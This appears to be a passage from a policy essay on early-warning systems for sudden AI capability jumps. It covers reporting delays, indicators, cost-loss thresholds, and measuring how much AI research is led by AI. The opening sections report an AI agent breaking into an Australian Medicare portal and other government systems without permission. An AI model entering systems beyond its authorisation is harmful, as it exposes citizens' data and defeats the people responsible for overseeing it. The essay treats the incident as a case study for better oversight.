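The documents show that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, though it may have found it a little earlier. OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia's staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

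Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). The complaint is fair, but it covers only the middle period. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days, Australia would have been told roughly two weeks sooner and still waited more than two months. California's law probably would not have applied anyway, since as passed it mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the reports go to California.

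The longest delay came from slow detection inside the company, which no reporting deadline can shorten. Services Australia had not spotted the intrusion either. The last nine days of delay were inside the government, which could have avoided most of them by naming a person to receive such notices. The failed attempt on the other agency was an earlier signal, and a running count of agents' attempts to enter systems without permission would have registered it that same morning.

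Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three government systems besides the portal were potentially compromised.

### Four parts of a better system

The record of tournaments, surveys and scanning units suggests a system with four parts. Nobody has built such a system for AI, so the design is an inference from the successes and failures of these separate efforts.

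The first part is a short list of measured indicators, with thresholds fixed in advance. Forecasters and officials argue less about a number than about whether AI is "transformative". Where possible, indicators should have no upper limit, because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, as Sarma and colleagues note.

Such a record can go out of date within months, as their own list did. In early 2026 they wrote that AI systems were well below expert level on the FrontierMath problems and had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own. The Medicare agent broke into its portal in June, and by September AI systems had scored 94% on FrontierMath. A government that updated the list once a year would still have been planning on the old entries.

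The second part is a set of forecasts for the same indicators 6 to 24 months ahead, given as full probability distributions. Full distributions would also show the size of a jump, which yes/no questions and fixed ranges can hide. The range of dates suits both scoring and planning. Forecasts more than a few years ahead have a poor record, and officials need forecasts at least as far ahead as their response takes to prepare. England's health service gets warnings about new medicines up to two years before launch so it has time to prepare.

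Sarma and colleagues also recommend tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, because nobody can yet have a track record of forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasts of AGI are also unstable. In one large survey, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year.

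The third part is a standing process for finding new questions. A small team could meet monthly and collect ideas from company staff, government scanners, incident reports and AI forecasting programs. It would add questions, retire saturated ones and keep a dated list of rejected ideas. After the Medicare breach, for example, it would have added a question on how many government systems AI agents would enter without permission in the next year.

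The fourth part is an official who must respond in writing within 14 days when an indicator crosses its threshold, or when forecasters think it probably will. The official could decide to do nothing, but would have to give a reason and name the evidence that would change the decision. Most of the earlier American forecasts had no such reader. Over time, the written responses would create a record of whether forecasts changed decisions, which those programmes never had.

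Sarma and colleagues would disagree with part of this. They recommend explicit triggers for reassessment but warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed policy. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated hard benchmarks, and no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people disagree about what crossing one means. These are good reasons to avoid automatic penalties or bans, but weaker reasons to avoid automatic reviews, since a government that waits for agreement before reviewing may never review anything.

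### When is a warning worth acting on?

Suppose a protective measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting is therefore worthwhile when C is less than pL, or

p > C / L

This is the cost-loss rule, which meteorologists have long used to decide, for instance, whether a farmer should protect a crop from frost. L is the loss that the measure would prevent, so if a measure stops only half the damage, the event must be twice as likely to justify it.

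The table applies the rule to three responses to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. All the sums are invented.

| Response | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Act when the chance of a jump exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put government inspectors in the leading companies | $30 million | $3 billion | 1% |
| Test each new model before the company uses it internally | $500 million | $5 billion | 10% |
| Halt the largest training runs for three months | $40 billion | $100 billion | 40% |

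A forecast of 6% therefore justifies inspectors but neither of the other measures, and so does a forecast of 5% or 8%.

The rule is least reliable for cheap precautions against rare events, because it takes hundreds of resolved questions to show that a forecaster can tell 1% from 5%. If a measure is worth taking at any probability over 1%, and forecasters say 1% or 2%, it is sensible to take it and put the effort elsewhere. The rule also leaves out side effects such as lost research, and it requires someone to put a figure on L, though officials who try and fail to do so will still learn what they disagree about.

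### A worked example: how much AI research does AI do?

Sarma and colleagues regard the automation of AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. If AI systems do much of this research, progress could speed up inside a company before any effects appear in the wider economy. One of their suggested triggers is that AI systems have substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. At that point, they argue, planners should revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which AI advances slowly.

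Anthropic has published estimates that its model Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August, the figure behind the news report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

With only two figures, different projections give very different dates. If the share keeps rising by 25 points every six months, it reaches 50% in February 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, as new technologies often do when they replace old ones, the odds of a task being led by AI multiply by about 35 every six months, and the share passed 50% in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. An official who saw only one of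 these projections would be badly misled about how much is known.

The first question for forecasters could read: "What percentage of AI research and development work at the company will AI lead in June 2027?" The same question would run for December 2027 and June 2028, and for each leading company. The resolution criteria need more care than the question:

- AI leads a task if it chose the method and carried it out, and no person changed the plan. A person may have set the goal and approved the result.
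- Each task counts in proportion to the hours that a skilled person would have needed, so that a company cannot move the figure by splitting up its work.
- An outside evaluator draws 400 tasks at random from the company's records each month, and two people grade each one.

With 400 equally weighted tasks and a true share of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points, so the estimate would usually fall within five points of the truth. Unequal weights would increase the error somewhat, but the estimate would still be precise enough for a figure that can move 25 points in six months.

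When an early-warning system triggers depends heavily on which measure it tracks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude would therefore have crossed a 50% threshold on code by May, when, according to the August estimate, it still led well under half of the research. Engineers also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude's suggested next step in a research session beat the researcher's 64% of the time, but Anthropic tested this only on 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour.

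A second question has to cover the pace of progress because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, companies may need to automate a rising share of their work just to keep progress at its present rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study of this by the evaluation group METR inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

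It can be hard to judge whether anything has crossed a threshold, as the pace figure shows. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the company had plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read Anthropic's report as showing that the company had crossed it.

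Anthropic could also change the threshold itself. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. The new threshold may well be better, but a government that relied on it would have a warning system that the company could alter. The government should set its own thresholds and publish any change with a reason.

When an estimate is this uncertain, the probability that the true figure exceeds two is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. Mowshowitz gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. If the uncertainty is symmetrical in ratio terms, the midpoint is √(1.3 × 3), or 1.97, and the chance that the true figure is above two is slightly under 50%. An official can apply the cost-loss rule to that probability, whereas "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests there is nothing to decide.

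The next step is to connect the indicator to the event officials fear, here a jump in capabilities too fast for them to respond to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a jump has a 20% chance within a year if the share of AI-led research passes 80%, and a 2% chance if it does not. If forecasters give a 25% chance of passing 80%, the chance of a jump is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 2% = 6.5%. If the share then passes 50%, forecasters might raise the chance of it passing 80% to one in two, which would raise the chance of a jump to 11%. Officials can then use the costs given earlier to set thresholds and responses.

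| Measured share | Chance of a jump | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, which Anthropic's estimate passed in August 2026 | 6.5% | Sends inspectors and replaces the company's estimate with a monthly audited one |
| 50% | 11% | Requires tests before internal use, and has departments revise plans that assume slow progress |
| 80% | 20% | Holds an emergency review within a week, with a halt to training among the options |

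Even at 80%, this evidence alone does not meet the 40% requirement for a halt, so a second sign would be needed. If the measured pace were three times as likely to triple when a jump was coming as when it was not, seeing it triple would raise the chance of a jump from 20% to 43%, enough to meet the requirement.

As with question clusters, the calculation depends most on unscored judgements, here the 20% and the 2%. Writing them down at least shows an official which numbers to question. Someone who thinks shortages of chips or new ideas will hold back progress would replace the 20% with perhaps 4%. Passing 50% would then leave the chance of a jump at 3%, enough to justify inspectors but not tests before internal use.

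### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose that one quarter in 20 brings a technology shock, that the system sounds an alarm in 80% of such quarters, and that it also sounds one in 10% of the quiet ones. Over 20 quarters it produces on average

- 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 true alarms, and
- 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 false alarms.

About 30% of the alarms (0.8 of 2.7) are real. Officials who expected a shock after every alarm would stop trusting the system within a couple of years, even though it was working as designed.

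An alarm that is right 30% of the time can still be useful. The baseline chance of a shock in a quarter is 5%. It rises to 30% when the alarm sounds and falls to 0.2 / 17.3, or about 1%, when it doesn't. By the cost-loss rule, a measure that costs less than 1% of the loss it prevents is worth taking in every quarter. One that costs between 1% and 30% is worth taking only when the alarm sounds, and one that costs more than 30% needs more evidence than a single alarm.

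If a measure costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, never acting costs an average of 5 a quarter and always acting costs 10. Acting only on alarms costs 2.35, of which 1.35 is for the measure and 1 is for losses from shocks the system misses. The system therefore cuts the average cost by more than half compared with never acting, even though seven in ten alarms are false.

Reducing false alarms does more to make alarms reliable than catching more shocks does. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5% raises the share of alarms that are real from 30% to 46%, while improving the detection rate from 80% to 95% raises it only to 33%. A second alarm from an independent indicator would increase the chance of a shock from 30% to 77%, though two figures from one company's research department are hardly independent.

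The 80% detection rate is the weak point because nobody can check it. Estimating a detection rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 64 shocks, or about 320 years at one shock every five years. A government could check the system's false-alarm rate much sooner. It could also test the system on smaller events that happen often enough to give a usable sample, such as a benchmark score that lands in the top tenth of the forecast distribution.

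### Forecast, measure or prepare?

People who want governments to be readier for AI disagree about where the money should go. Some would spend it on better forecasting, and Sarma and colleagues have the most detailed plan for this. They want independent teams to challenge the assumptions of influential models, a wider range of methods, and forecasts tied to choices, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment policy. Their staff used language models to write most of the plan's first draft, which the researchers then directed, checked and revised.

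The report rates trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific predicted dates as weak ones. It also warns that on the shortest timelines, much of what it proposes would arrive too late to matter. It argues that forecasting is useful because it helps officials decide what to watch and when to look again, and because a forecast, like a military contingency, can justify a plan even when people disagree about how likely it is.

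The events of 2026 favour those who prefer to measure. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These are well-informed people who follow the subject full time, and they changed their minds because METR looked inside the company. Public data would not have settled the question, since someone who saw only the released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at the old rate. The unreleased models made that argument hard to defend.

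Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help rival developers. That is a real concern, and a government would also want to keep the details from foreign developers, but it could read the full version. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for it. Anthropic also gave METR access voluntarily, and the assessment covers only one company. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to hesitate to share such figures unilaterally, and suggest voluntary commitments or agreements that the government arranges.

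Measurement also shows officials what is happening now. METR finished its work in October, and by its account the acceleration was already under way. This gives early warning of what might follow, such as AI that improves itself with little human help, but only if somebody judges how likely the next step is. So an office that measures will end up forecasting even if it doesn't intend to, and it would do better to write its forecasts down and score them.

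The third group would prepare for shocks whatever the forecast. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes. They would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win a race or slow one down. The third group would also run rehearsals like the RAND exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an invented AI crisis.

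Unlike the two alternatives, preparation can help with a shock that nobody thought to ask about. A tested list of whom to call would have helped Australia in September whether or not anyone had forecast an AI break-in. The objection is that preparation has no natural limit. Sarma and colleagues point out that the argument from catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, while the harms of excessive caution, such as research that nobody does, are hard to see.

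Under the cost-loss rule, a government should permanently maintain contact lists, exercises and trained staff, because they cost so little compared with the losses they might prevent that no forecast is likely to change the decision. Mandatory testing or a halt to training is too expensive to keep in place just in case, so a government needs a warning before using such measures, and the warning is only as good as the measurements behind it. Of the two remaining budget items, tournaments and access to the companies, access looks more urgent. Tournaments are cheap and AI forecasters are making them cheaper, but no government can buy the most important figures on the open market. For example, a forecaster predicting what share of a rival company's research AI will lead next June would first have to guess the current share.
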